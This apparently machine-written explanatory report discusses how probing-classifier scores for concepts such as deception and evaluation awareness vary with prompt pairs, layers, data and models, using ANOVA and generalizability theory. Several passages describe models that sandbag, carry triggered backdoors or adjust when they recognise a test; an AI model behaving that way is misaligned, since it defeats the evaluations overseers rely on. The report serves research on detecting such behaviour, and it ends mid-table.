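# Why probing classifier results vary with the probe, the data and the model

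## What a probe score is and what goes into it

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out whether a given concept can be read from them. The concept may be grammatical, such as the tense of a verb, or harder to define, such as whether a statement is false or an answer deceptive. Training changes only the probe and leaves the network fixed. The probe's score is its performance on texts it did not see in training, which papers usually report as accuracy or AUROC (both explained below).

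A high score means that a classifier can decode the concept from the activations, but not that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a layer can hold leftovers of earlier processing that no later computation uses. A low score is more ambiguous, because the information may be absent or the probe may be too simple to extract it. The score also changes with how researchers build the probe, which texts they use and which model they study, and this report examines how large those changes are.

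### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the dominant architecture for language models, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each token separately. Both parts add their output to the existing vector and leave the rest of it in place. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At layer $\ell$ it is the original embedding plus everything that the layers so far have written:

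$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

"Activations" is the general term for a model's intermediate values, and most of the probes discussed here use activations from the residual stream. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer adds its output to the stream, where it stays until a later layer removes it, so a probe may be able to detect the same concept over a range of layers.

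A model with 40 layers that reads a text of 50 tokens produces 2,000 such vectors, but the classifier needs one vector per text, or at least one score. The definition of a probe doesn't specify which layer to read or how to reduce that layer's 50 vectors to one vector or score, so whoever builds the probe has to decide both.

### One probe, from labelled texts to a score

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained deception probes on Gemma 2 9B IT, an open-weight chat model. Their baseline recipe includes every step in producing a probe score.

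The probe's training data starts with about 200 short factual statements, some true and some false. Each statement is given to Gemma twice as if it were the model's own answer, once after the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and once after the same instruction with "deceptive" in place of "honest". Two contrasting instructions like these are called a prompt pair, or in some papers an "instruction pair" or "wrapper". The probe is trained to tell which of the two instructions preceded the statement, so the pair also supplies the labels. The statements are off-policy texts because Gemma did not write them. Texts that the probed model generated itself are on-policy.

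The researchers then ran the model, recorded the residual stream at layer 20 and averaged it over all tokens of the answer except the last five. They left out those five so that the remaining text, such as "The blue whale is the...", would not yet be true or false. The probe therefore cannot learn to recognise false statements and has to rely on whatever effect the instruction had on the activations.

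The averaging step is token aggregation, often called pooling, and papers do it in very different ways. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, averages over all prompt tokens except the start marker and blank tokens. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports layer-by-layer results from the last token alone. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, use the punctuation mark that ends a statement, because a preliminary experiment had shown that activations around that point influence whether the model judges the statement true or false. For a linear probe, averaging the vectors and scoring the result gives the same score as scoring every token and averaging the scores, but taking the highest token score gives a different result.

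What remains is to fit the classifier. Natarajan and colleagues first standardised the activations, subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A linear probe on such inputs computes, in the notation of *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026),

$$s(x) = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{z}(x) + b$$

where $\mathbf{z}(x)$ is the standardised vector for text $x$, and $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and intercept. Logistic regression, the method that Natarajan and colleagues used, converts $s$ into a probability and searches for the weights that make the correct training labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. The difference of class means involves no search: one averages the activations of the positive examples, subtracts the average of the negative ones, and scores a new text by how far it lies along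 the resulting direction. The two methods can disagree. If the direction for truth overlaps with the direction for some unrelated feature, Marks and Tegmark show, logistic regression tilts away from the overlap while the difference of means stays on the truth direction.

The last step is to test the probe. Natarajan and colleagues scored theirs on ten datasets of Gemma's own answers in scenarios involving various kinds of deception, none of which resembled the probe's training data. Testing a probe on data from a different source than its training data is called transfer. The same baseline probe on the same model reached an AUROC of 0.984 on a dataset in which the prompt tells the model to lie, but 0.374, which is worse than guessing, on questions from MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie. When the researchers instead trained a new probe on 80% of each test dataset and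 scored it on the remaining 20%, it reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Low transfer scores therefore do not show that Gemma's activations lack the distinction between honest and deceptive answers. However, the near-perfect scores may partly reflect superficial regularities within each dataset, which the control tasks in a later section are designed to check.

### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of test texts that the probe classifies correctly. It requires a threshold, which for the linear probe above is zero, with higher scores counted as positive. Accuracy also needs to be compared with chance, since 50% is no better than chance with two equally common classes but ten times chance with twenty.

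AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms as the decision threshold changes. Equivalently, it is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

Suppose three deceptive answers receive the scores 2.1, 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest answers receive 0.6, −0.3 and −1.2. Pairing each deceptive answer with each honest one gives nine pairs. The deceptive answer scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. (A tied pair would count as half.) With the threshold at zero, the probe misclassifies only the honest answer at 0.6, so its accuracy is 5/6, or about 0.83.

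On a new dataset, the same probe might produce scores that are all 3 points higher, perhaps because the texts are longer or more formal. The order of the scores stays the same, so the AUROC is still 8/9. But all six scores are now above zero, so the probe classifies every answer as deceptive and accuracy falls to 3/6. Using the probe to flag deceptive answers requires a threshold, and the AUROC doesn't show that the old one has stopped working.

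If the new dataset instead reverses the sign of every score, the AUROC drops to 1/9. A value that far below 0.5 indicates that the probe separates the classes well but ranks them in the wrong order. According to Noël, studies of evaluation awareness, or whether a model registers that it is being tested, usually report the largest value of $|\text{AUROC} - 0.5|$ over all layers. This statistic deliberately ignores the order, so 8/9 and 1/9 count as equally good.

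The name a paper gives its probe score may not match the measure it used. For example, *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* uses "probe accuracy" to mean an average held-out AUROC.

### Three groups of choices

In *Probing Classifiers* (2022), a critical review of the method, Belinkov writes the score as a function of four arguments, $\text{PERF}(g, f, D_O, D_P)$. Here $g$ is the probe, $D_P$ the labelled dataset used to train and test it, $f$ the model under study and $D_O$ the data that model was trained on. In practice $f$ and $D_O$ come together, because a downloaded model has already been trained, so the arguments form three groups: the probe, the labelled dataset, and the model with its training data. Marks and Tegmark used much the same division when they varied the probe's training data, the probing technique and the model's scale.

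| Group | What it includes | In the deception probe above |
|---|---|---|
| Probe construction | Prompt pair, layer, token aggregation, features, classifier and its settings | "Honest" and "deceptive" person; layer 20; mean over all but the last five answer tokens; standardised residual stream; logistic regression |
| Data source | Corpus, domain, author and labelling method of the training and test texts | Training: short facts, off-policy. Test: ten deception datasets, on-policy |
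| Model identity | Family, size, version, training history | Gemma 2 9B IT |

The prompt pair could belong to either of the first two groups. It could count as data because it is text that passes through the model with everything else and determines which class an example belongs to. But a researcher can change the pair without changing any statements, and Noël isolates its effect this way, by wrapping identical task text in many different framings. From here on, the prompt pair counts as construction, because the person who builds the probe chooses it and can keep it when the corpus changes.

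Even one concept in one model can be probed in many ways. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) lists ten probes for evaluation awareness. Four are differences of means, each computed from a different selection of prompts: a set of 16 pairs, a subset of four of those pairs, and two single pairs from different sources. The other six use labelled sentences from the model's reasoning and combine three definitions of the positive class with two classifiers. Each probe has its own layer.

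The groups also interact, so the best layer for one model or prompt pair may not be the best for another. The next section covers the statistical methods needed to divide the variation in scores among factors and their interactions.

### From grammar to deception

Belinkov traces the method to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. The word "probe" appears the next year in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, where Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a linear classifier to every layer of image-recognition networks and compared the classifiers to thermometers placed at many points. On ResNet-50, a standard image model, the probes' error fell almost without interruption from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. But in a smaller network for handwritten digits,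 the random layers cut the probes' error from 8% to 2% before any training, so a low probe error does not prove that a network has learned anything.

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to sentences in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*. They built ten tasks, from counting words to naming the tense of the main verb, each with 100,000 training sentences and balanced classes. They made sure that no verb form to be classified appeared in both the training and test sentences. Even so, a simple classifier that saw only which words a sentence contained, and no activations, got the tense right 77.7% of the time, against a chance level of 50%. It could infer the tense from the other verbs, because in 95% of the test sentences the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence. A probe that scored 80% on this task would therefore have done only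 slightly better than a classifier that used no activations.

By the time of Belinkov's review, there were many probing results but little agreement on how to interpret them. He imagines an experiment that yields a score of 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. He also notes that hardly anyone had studied how the choice of dataset affects the score.

Since 2023, researchers have moved from probing for truth to probing for deceptive intent and then evaluation awareness. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network on a language model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. The survey *Usable XAI* (2024) reports an accuracy of 60% to 80% for this probe. Other researchers soon found that such probes failed on statements containing the word "not". Training on affirmative and negated statements together fixed this failure, according to *Truth is Universal* (2024),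 and the resulting probe also worked on new topics. In work on deceptive intent, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) studied models with an implanted backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. They took the difference between the mean activations on two sets of prompts, one in which the assistant answers "yes" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous and one in which it answers "no". Barez and colleagues report that this simple direction identified the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) introduced the honest-and-deceptive prompt pair described above. Researchers then turned to evaluation awareness, because a model that recognises a test and adjusts to it would make the test's results unreliable.

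With these newer concepts, people began to treat the score as a fact about the model. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs above 0.96 on test sets that included sandbagging, which means deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. Natarajan and colleagues used the same default prompt pair on Gemma 2 9B IT and got an AUROC of 0.518 on sandbagging. The gap could come from a difference in how detectable sandbagging is inside each model. It could also come from the answers, since Gemma wrote its own, or from the layer, which has to be chosen again for a new model. The comparison cannot separate these causes.

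Claims about scale have the same problem. To test whether larger models are more aware of being evaluated, researchers have computed evaluation-awareness scores for series of models and correlated the scores with parameter count. Noël discusses two such studies, one of 15 models and one of 11, which found relationships of opposite sign. Each group chose a single way to phrase "this is an evaluation", and the published score doesn't show which phrasing was used.

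## How variation in scores is divided among its sources

Analysis of variance (ANOVA) divides the variation in a set of scores among the factors that a study varied. A factor might be the recipe for building a probe or the benchmark that supplies the test texts. Each recipe or benchmark in the study is a level of its factor.

Suppose that researchers build probes by two recipes, A and B, and test both on two benchmarks, X and Y, with these made-up AUROCs:

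| | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Recipe B | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

ANOVA writes the score of recipe $r$ on benchmark $b$ as a sum:

$$X_{rb} = \mu + \alpha_r + \beta_b + (\alpha\beta)_{rb}$$

The grand mean $\mu$ is 0.75. The main effect $\alpha_r$ is a recipe's mean minus the grand mean, which is zero for both recipes. The benchmark main effects $\beta_b$ are +0.05 for X and −0.05 for Y. The interaction $(\alpha\beta)_{rb}$ is what remains of a score after subtracting the other terms. For recipe A on benchmark X, it is 0.90 − 0.75 − 0 − 0.05 = 0.10. It is also 0.10 for B on Y, and it is −0.10 for A on Y and B on X.

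To find each source's share of the variation, one squares its effects, adds them up over all cells and divides by the total sum of squares. This share is usually called eta-squared ($\eta^2$). In the example, the four scores lie 0.15, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.05 away from the grand mean, so the total sum of squares is 0.05. The recipes contribute nothing, the benchmarks contribute 4 × 0.05² = 0.01, or 20%, and the interaction contributes 4 × 0.10² = 0.04, or 80%. In *TabReliBench*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) apply the same decomposition to a grid of datasets and prediction models, and note that the squares add up exactly to the total as long as every cell has a score.

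The recipe affects scores even though its share of the variation is 0%. Switching from A to B lowers the score by 0.20 on X and raises it by 0.20 on Y, and these changes cancel when each recipe's scores are averaged with equal weight on both benchmarks. A later section drops the equal weighting.

### Seeds and the residual

With one score per cell, some of the 80% may be noise. Another random seed might have given recipe A 0.85 instead of 0.90 on X, which would have changed the interaction, and one run isn't enough to tell how much of the interaction would recur in a rerun. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, has this problem even with 14,400 scores. It crosses 300 writers, two tasks, six text encoders and four scoring methods but has only one score per combination, so its analysis includes the four-way interaction in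 the residual, the variation that no factor explains.

Separating the two takes repeated runs. Usually the seeds are nested in the cells, so the spread within each cell goes into the residual. A main effect of "first seed" would be meaningless because the first seed for A on X is unrelated to the first seed for B on Y. Hung (2026) treats repeats this way in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*. Hung asked eight language models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown, through five prompt formats or "instruments", with five repeats each. Zhao and colleagues drew five train–test splits per dataset and gave every prediction model the same five. Their splits are therefore crossed with the models, and an unusually easy split helps all the models. Probing studies can have both kinds of seed, one that sets a classifier's starting weights and one that draws a split that all recipes share.

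### Eta-squared and omega-squared

Now give each cell of the example two seeds, one scoring 0.10 above the value in the table and one 0.10 below. The cell means stay the same, but there are eight scores and a residual:

| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | $\eta^2$ | $\omega^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Benchmark | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | 11% | 0% |
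| Recipe × benchmark | 0.08 | 1 | 0.08 | 44% | 30% |
| Residual | 0.08 | 4 | 0.02 | 44% | |

Even if two benchmarks were equally hard, seed noise would make their sample means differ slightly, and eta-squared includes that chance difference in the benchmark's effect. Kroes and Finley (2023), in *Demystifying Omega Squared*, give this as the reason eta-squared describes a sample well but overestimates the effect in the population. The mean square is the sum of squares divided by the degrees of freedom, and a factor with $L$ levels has $L - 1$ degrees of freedom. In the table, the benchmark's mean square is no larger than the residual's, so noise alone could account for the benchmark's 11% share of the variation.

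Omega-squared ($\omega^2$) subtracts the part that noise would be expected to produce. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* gives the formula for fixed factors (a term explained below) as

$$\omega^2 = \frac{df_{\text{effect}}\,(MS_{\text{effect}} - MS_{\text{error}})}{SS_{\text{total}} + MS_{\text{error}}}$$

This is (0.08 − 0.02)/(0.18 + 0.02) = 0.30 for the interaction, zero for the benchmark, and slightly negative for the recipe. The table shows the negative value as zero.

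The bias in a factor's raw share of the sum of squares grows with the factor's number of levels. If two classifiers are crossed with 30 prompt pairs and all 60 probe scores are pure noise, the classifier gets on average 1/59 of the total sum of squares, or 2%, while the prompt pair and the interaction get 29/59 each, or 49%. Anyone who compared these raw shares would conclude that the prompt pair matters far more than the classifier, though neither has any effect. Lakens (2015, *Why you should use omega squared*) found the same pattern in simulations. The bias was larger with four groups than with two, and for small effects it exceeded the true effect even with dozens of participants per group. With large samples, the raw share and omega squared usually differ little.

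When no ready-made correction for a bias exists, researchers can estimate the bias by simulation. Hung's main result is a ratio, the share of the model-specific signal that changes with the instrument. Hung generated 200 artificial datasets with the same dimensions as the real data, but gave each model one fixed set of preferences so that the instrument had no effect. The ratio should have been zero, but it averaged 0.278 and exceeded 0.365 in 5% of the datasets. The real data gave 0.876, so the finding holds, but a ratio of 0.3 could have come from bias alone.

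### Fixed and random effects

A factor is fixed when a study's conclusions concern only the levels tested, and random when those levels are a sample from a larger set that the conclusions should also cover. The same factor can be fixed in one study and random in another. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats test items and prompt wordings as random but the language models that act as judges as fixed, because researchers pick judges deliberately and rarely want to generalise to a population of judges. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) treats models, benchmarks and scaffolds (the software around a model) all as random, because its question is whether a model would keep its position if someone changed the scaffold or the benchmark.

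Psycholinguists found that treating a random factor as fixed can produce too many false positives. An experiment might measure how fast 40 people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs. The usual analysis averaged each person's reading times for the nouns and for the verbs, then tested whether the difference held across people. This treats the people as a sample but the 40 words as the whole language. If the experimenter happened to choose easy nouns, adding participants makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. Herbert Clark named this mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in 1973. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that in extreme cases the rate of false positives was at least ten times what the test was supposed to allow.

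Clark's remedy combines a test across people, $F_1$, with a test across words, $F_2$:

$$\min F' = \frac{F_1 F_2}{F_1 + F_2}$$

$\min F'$ is always smaller than both $F_1$ and $F_2$. Schuurman (2011) gives an example in which an effect is significant by $F_1$, marginal by $F_2$ and far from significant by $\min F'$ (p = 0.195). Raaijmakers and colleagues objected in 1999 that experimenters seldom choose words at random. They match the words across conditions or rotate them among participants, which removes much of the bias in $F_1$.

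Both the fallacy and the objection also apply to probing. Noël says that using a single prompt pair commits this fallacy, because the pair is one of many that a researcher could have written. Using the same pair for every model is a form of matching, which cancels any advantage that the pair gives all models equally but not an advantage that it gives one model over another (the model-by-prompt interaction). Adding test items does not help either. In Messing's simulations of language-model evaluations, confidence intervals that ignored the choice of prompt and judge became less trustworthy as the number of items grew, because the intervals narrowed while the error from prompts and judges stayed the same size.

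A mixed-effects model contains fixed and random factors together. For a study that compares classifiers $c$ over a sample of models $m$ and prompt pairs $p$, it could be

$$X_{cmp} = \mu + \gamma_c + u_m + v_p + w_{mp} + \varepsilon_{cmp}$$

where $\gamma_c$ is a fixed effect with one estimate per classifier. The terms $u_m$, $v_p$ and $w_{mp}$ are random, so the fit estimates a variance for each of them: how much models differ, how much prompt pairs differ, and how much the effect of a pair depends on the model. Software commonly fits such models by restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which looks for the variances that make the data most probable after allowing for the degrees of freedom that the fixed effects use up. Baayen, in *Statistics in Psycholinguistics*, recommends these models over separate analyses by person and by word.

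A mixed-effects model also has the advantage of not needing a score in every cell. Hung's ANOVA estimator did need one, so three of the eight models had to be excluded because 158 of 3,000 cells could not be scored. A mixed-effects model could have kept those models' remaining scores, but it would not have fixed the cause of the gaps, which came almost entirely from models that refused, gave the same answer throughout or ran out of tokens.

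### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory uses random effects to estimate how well a measurement would hold up if repeated under other, equally acceptable conditions. Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam set it out in a 1972 book on behavioural measurement, and Robert Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001) is a later full treatment. The theory extends older test theory, which split an observed score into a true score and a single error term, by dividing the error among its sources.

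Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, explains the theory with an imaginary test of writing ability. The people who take the test are the objects of measurement. The essay topics and the raters are facets, the theory's word for factors that describe the conditions of measurement. In a comparison of probe scores between models, the models take the place of the people, and the facets might be prompt pairs $p$ and blocks of test items $i$:

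$$X_{mpi} = \mu + \nu_m + \nu_p + \nu_i + \nu_{mp} + \nu_{mi} + \nu_{pi} + \nu_{mpi}$$

Each term has its own variance, called a variance component. A model's universe score is the average it would get over every acceptable prompt pair and item, and $\sigma^2_m$ is the variance of these scores across models. The component $\sigma^2_{mp}$ roughly reflects how much the ranking of the models changes from one prompt pair to the next. The last component, $\sigma^2_{mpi}$, also contains the residual if each cell has only one score.

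The estimates come from the mean squares. With prompt pairs as the only facet and $n_p$ of them in the study,

$$\hat\sigma^2_{mp} = MS_{mp}, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_m = \frac{MS_m - MS_{mp}}{n_p}$$

The subtraction is needed because an interaction alone makes the models' averages differ when the study has only a few prompt pairs. It can produce a negative number, even though a variance cannot be negative. In the original two-by-two example, the same calculation gives (0.01 − 0.04)/2 = −0.015 for the benchmarks. Researchers normally report such a value as zero, so the benchmarks have 20% of the sum of squares but none of the estimated variance. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) keeps the negative values while it solves for the remaining components and sets them to zero only at the end. Hung points out that such a zero means the design could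 not separate the factor from noise, and the factor may still have an effect.

Brennan calls the study that estimates the components a G study. A D study (D for decision) then uses them to predict how reliable another design would be, for example one that averages over $k$ prompt pairs and $n$ item blocks. Averaging divides each component by the number of conditions it runs over. If the purpose is to rank the models, only the terms that involve the model count as error:

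$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{\sigma^2_{mp}}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mi}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mpi}}{kn}, \qquad E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_\delta}$$

$E\rho^2$ is the relative coefficient, or simply the generalizability coefficient. It is the share of the observed differences between models that one can expect to persist with new prompt pairs and new items. A prompt pair that raises every model's score equally does not affect the ranking, so $\sigma^2_p$ does not appear. It does matter to a claim about a level, such as "this model scores above 0.9". The absolute coefficient, $\Phi$, therefore adds the terms without the model:

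$$\sigma^2_\Delta = \sigma^2_\delta + \frac{\sigma^2_p}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2_i}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{pi}}{kn}, \qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_\Delta}$$

In Brennan's example with three essay topics and two raters, the relative coefficient is 0.74 and the absolute one 0.68.

To see what averaging over prompt pairs can do, let the model variance be 1, the model-by-prompt variance 9 and everything else zero. The relative coefficient is then $1/(1 + 9/k)$:

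| Prompt pairs averaged, $k$ | Relative coefficient |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0.80 |
| 81 | 0.90 |

This calculation does not include the number of test items, so a study with a single prompt pair has a coefficient of 0.10 however many items it uses. If the prompt pairs also differed in how much they raise every model's score, with a variance of 6, the relative coefficient at nine pairs would still be 0.50, but the absolute coefficient would be 0.375.

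Adding prompt pairs also has a limit, because it shrinks only the terms with $k$ in the denominator. With an added model-by-item variance of 1 and one block of items, the coefficient cannot exceed 0.50, however many prompt pairs are used. Hung's study of AI preferences shows the same trade-off in real data. With five instruments and five repeats, the coefficient for a model's profile of preferences was 0.348. Hung projects that doubling the repeats would raise it to 0.378, doubling the instruments would raise it to 0.516, and reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments.

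A researcher can also treat a facet as fixed. In *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, Brennan (2003) does this with the essay topics, and the relative coefficient rises from 0.74 to 0.88 without any new data, because the interaction between people and topics moves from the error to the universe score. In the prompt-pair example, fixing the one prompt pair makes the 9 units of interaction count as real differences between models, and the coefficient rises from 0.10 to 1.00. Both figures are correct, but 1.00 applies only to claims about how the models score with that particular pair.

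### Limits of variance shares

A source's share of the variance depends on which models, prompts and other conditions the researchers included. Suppose models and prompt pairs each have a variance of 1, half the total. If the researchers choose more extreme wordings that double the spread between prompt pairs, the variance of the pairs rises to 4 and the models' share falls to 20%, even though the models haven't changed. When Zhao and colleagues added five established methods to a comparison of recent, rather similar models, the model and interaction shares both grew on regression tasks.

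In a more drastic case from probing, Noël analyzed seven models from three families, and the coefficient for comparing families with one prompt pair was 0.00002. Adding a fourth family raised it to 0.640. Noël rejects the higher figure because all the models in the fourth family had under two billion parameters, so the analysis could no longer distinguish differences between families from differences in size.

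The formulas also assume that the levels of a random factor are interchangeable attempts to measure the same thing. Messing therefore requires all prompt variants to keep the same task, content and answer format. Changing the answer format may change what the evaluation measures, and its effect then doesn't belong in the same variance as the effect of rewording. The levels should also be independent draws. Noël's 36 prompt pairs combine each of six evaluation framings with each of six deployment framings, so they use only 12 texts. Treating the pairs as 36 independent draws gave a coefficient of 0.629, while accounting for the shared framings gave 0.257.

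With few models, the estimate of how much models differ is poor, no matter how many scores each model has. Four models leave three degrees of freedom, so for normally distributed values, a 95% interval for the variance runs from about a third of the estimate to almost fourteen times the estimate. *Safety Under Scaffolding* reports a generalizability coefficient of 0.251 from five models, four scaffolds and four benchmarks, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879, so the ranking could be anything from useless to very good.

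Some shares are zero because of how the researchers prepared the data. Hung's five instruments produce scores in different units, so Hung standardised the scores within each combination of model and instrument. Every combination then has a mean of zero, which forces the model, instrument and model-by-instrument components to zero whatever the raw scores were. Standardising also removes this variation from the total, so the remaining shares grow. In the two-by-two example, subtracting each benchmark's mean raises the interaction's share from 80% to 100%.

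A source's share of the variance also depends on the denominator. Hung's 87.6% is the three-way interaction of model, instrument and outcome divided by the sum of that interaction and the model-by-outcome component. The same interaction is 18.6% of the total variance. The scale of the scores can change the shares too. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, the prompt-related terms accounted for 2.7% of the variance when accuracy was modelled directly and 6.1% when the log-odds of a correct answer were modelled instead.

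A factor's share of the variance in scores depends on how much the other factors contribute, so it does not measure the size of the factor's causal effect. Suppose that in two studies a change of classifier raises every AUROC by 0.04, and each classifier produces half the scores. The change then contributes a variance of 0.0004 in both studies. The classifier's share is 50% if the other sources of variation add up to 0.0004, but 1% if they add up to 0.0396. The model's share is also hard to interpret because researchers usually use existing models, which can differ in size, training data and tokenizer all at once. A large model share does not show which of these differences affected the scores.

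## Experiments that vary several factors at once

An experiment that changes only the layer shows the layer's effect at one setting of the other factors. Researchers have to vary the layer and the prompt pair together to compare their effects, or to find out whether the best layer depends on the prompt pair. Natarajan and colleagues varied four parts of a deception probe together, and Noël varied prompt pairs, test items and models together. Goyal, Cen and Ho retrained the same probes many times to separate two sources of random noise (*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026).

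### Four parts of a deception probe

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B IT with different combinations of prompt pair, layer, factual dataset and token aggregation. They ran an ANOVA on the probes' AUROCs, then repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a much larger model from another family.

| Factor | Levels | Share, Gemma 2 9B | Share, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
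| Prompt pair | Up to 57 | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 3 (20, 25 and 31 in Gemma) | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Factual dataset | 12 | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Token aggregation | 5 | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Residual | | 23.6% | 18.4% |

The prompt pair accounts for about 70% of the variation in both models. The large number of pairs cannot explain this, because if all 2,000 scores were pure noise, 57 pairs would account for an average of only 2.8% of the sum of squares (56/1,999).

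The researchers generated 57 prompt pairs with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sixteen target a type of deception, such as white lies, evasion or forgery. Another 34 reword the general contrast between honest and dishonest, and seven are controls for behaviour that is not deceptive, such as joking or role-play. The paper doesn't state how many of these pairs went into the ANOVA. Crossing all 57 with three layers, 12 datasets and five token rules would take 10,260 probes, so the 2,000 probes cover only some of the combinations or some of the pairs. (Eleven pairs, fully crossed, would give 1,980.) If the analysis included the controls, some of the 70.6% reflects the difference between probes for deception and probes for something else.

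It is also unclear which answers the researchers scored. According to the text, they used their validation set, which has 25 honest and 25 deceptive answers from each of three benchmarks, but the chart's caption refers to the ten evaluation datasets. If the text is right, they calculated the shares from 150 answers, none of them from MASK or the sandbagging dataset. In either case, the ANOVA did not include the benchmark as a factor, so it cannot show whether a prompt pair that helps on one benchmark hurts on another.

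The five shares for Gemma add up to 100%, so the residual of 23.6% contains every interaction. Natarajan and colleagues mention "minor interaction effects" between the prompt pair and the dataset but give no figure for them. Random seeds are an unlikely source of the residual, because logistic regression with a penalty has a single best solution and returns practically the same probe each time. Most of the residual must therefore come from interactions or from settings other than the four factors that also varied. Penalty strength may be one such setting, since the researchers tuned it during the same sweep.

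This weakens the conclusion about layers. The layer explained only 2.7% of the variance, so all later experiments used layer 20. The small share means that none of the three layers was much better than the others on average over the prompt pairs. A particular prompt pair could still work much better at layer 31, and that difference would be part of the residual variance. The three layers are also fairly close together, so their residual streams have much in common. The layer might have explained more of the variance if the range had been wider.

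The factual dataset's share is small partly because every statement appears in both classes. Whatever a statement adds to the activations is therefore similar in both, and the probe can't use it to tell them apart. This applies even though the 12 datasets differ a lot, with the original statements about the world, comparisons, if-then sentences, negations, chains of inference and a control with no fact at all. Natarajan and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that their probes detect an intent to deceive rather than particular content, but the design would favour the same result if the probes detected any other effect of the instruction, such as a change in tone. The result does support the practical conclusion that more varied facts would do little to improve this kind of probe.

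The researchers analyzed Gemma and Llama separately, so they could not measure how much of the variance came from the choice of model. The choice of prompt pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in one model and 71.0% in the other, so it matters about equally in both. This doesn't show that the same pairs work well in both, because the shares would be just as similar if Gemma's best pairs were Llama's worst.

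### Prompt pairs crossed with models

Testing whether models respond differently to the same prompt pairs requires analysing the models together. Noël did this for evaluation awareness with four Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The 36 prompt pairs combine each of six texts about an evaluation, such as a supervised trial that human overseers watch, with each of six about ordinary use, such as a private chat or a request from an application. The items are divided into four separate blocks, so the design has 4 × 36 × 4 = 576 scores, one for each combination of model, prompt pair and block. Each score is the largest value of $|\text{AUROC} - 0.5|$ over the model's layers.

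The model accounts for 0.8% of the variance in these scores. For a study with one prompt pair and one block of items, the relative coefficient is 0.018 and the absolute coefficient is 0.014, so less than 2% of the differences that such a study finds between the four models would be expected to persist with another prompt pair and other items.

Most of the error comes from the interaction between model and prompt pair, whose variance is 13.4 times that of the interaction between model and items. With unlimited items, the coefficient for one prompt pair would rise only to 0.021. By the formula in the previous section, the model-by-prompt variance is therefore about 47 times the variance between models. With unlimited prompt pairs and the same items, the coefficient would reach 0.541.

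The rankings show the same problem without any variance estimates. Each of the 36 prompt pairs ranks the four models, and Kendall's W measures how well such rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Noël found a W of 0.066. Random rankings would give 0.028 on average, while simulated studies of the same shape in which the models really differed had a median of 0.740. The models' average scores over all the prompt pairs also span only 0.023, compared with 0.102 for their published scores.

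A common target for the coefficient is 0.80. With the variance that Noël measured in the Qwen2.5 models, the coefficient cannot exceed 0.541, however many prompt pairs one adds. If the models instead differed as much as their published scores do, about nine pairs would be enough to reach 0.80. That assumption is generous, because the averaged scores are much closer together than the published ones.

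Four models leave only three degrees of freedom for the variance between models, so Noël repeated the experiment on six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models. Qwen3 has two chat templates, one of which lets the model reason before it answers, and the table lists both.

| Series | Models | Model share | Relative coefficient | Absolute coefficient | Model-by-prompt ÷ model-by-item variance |
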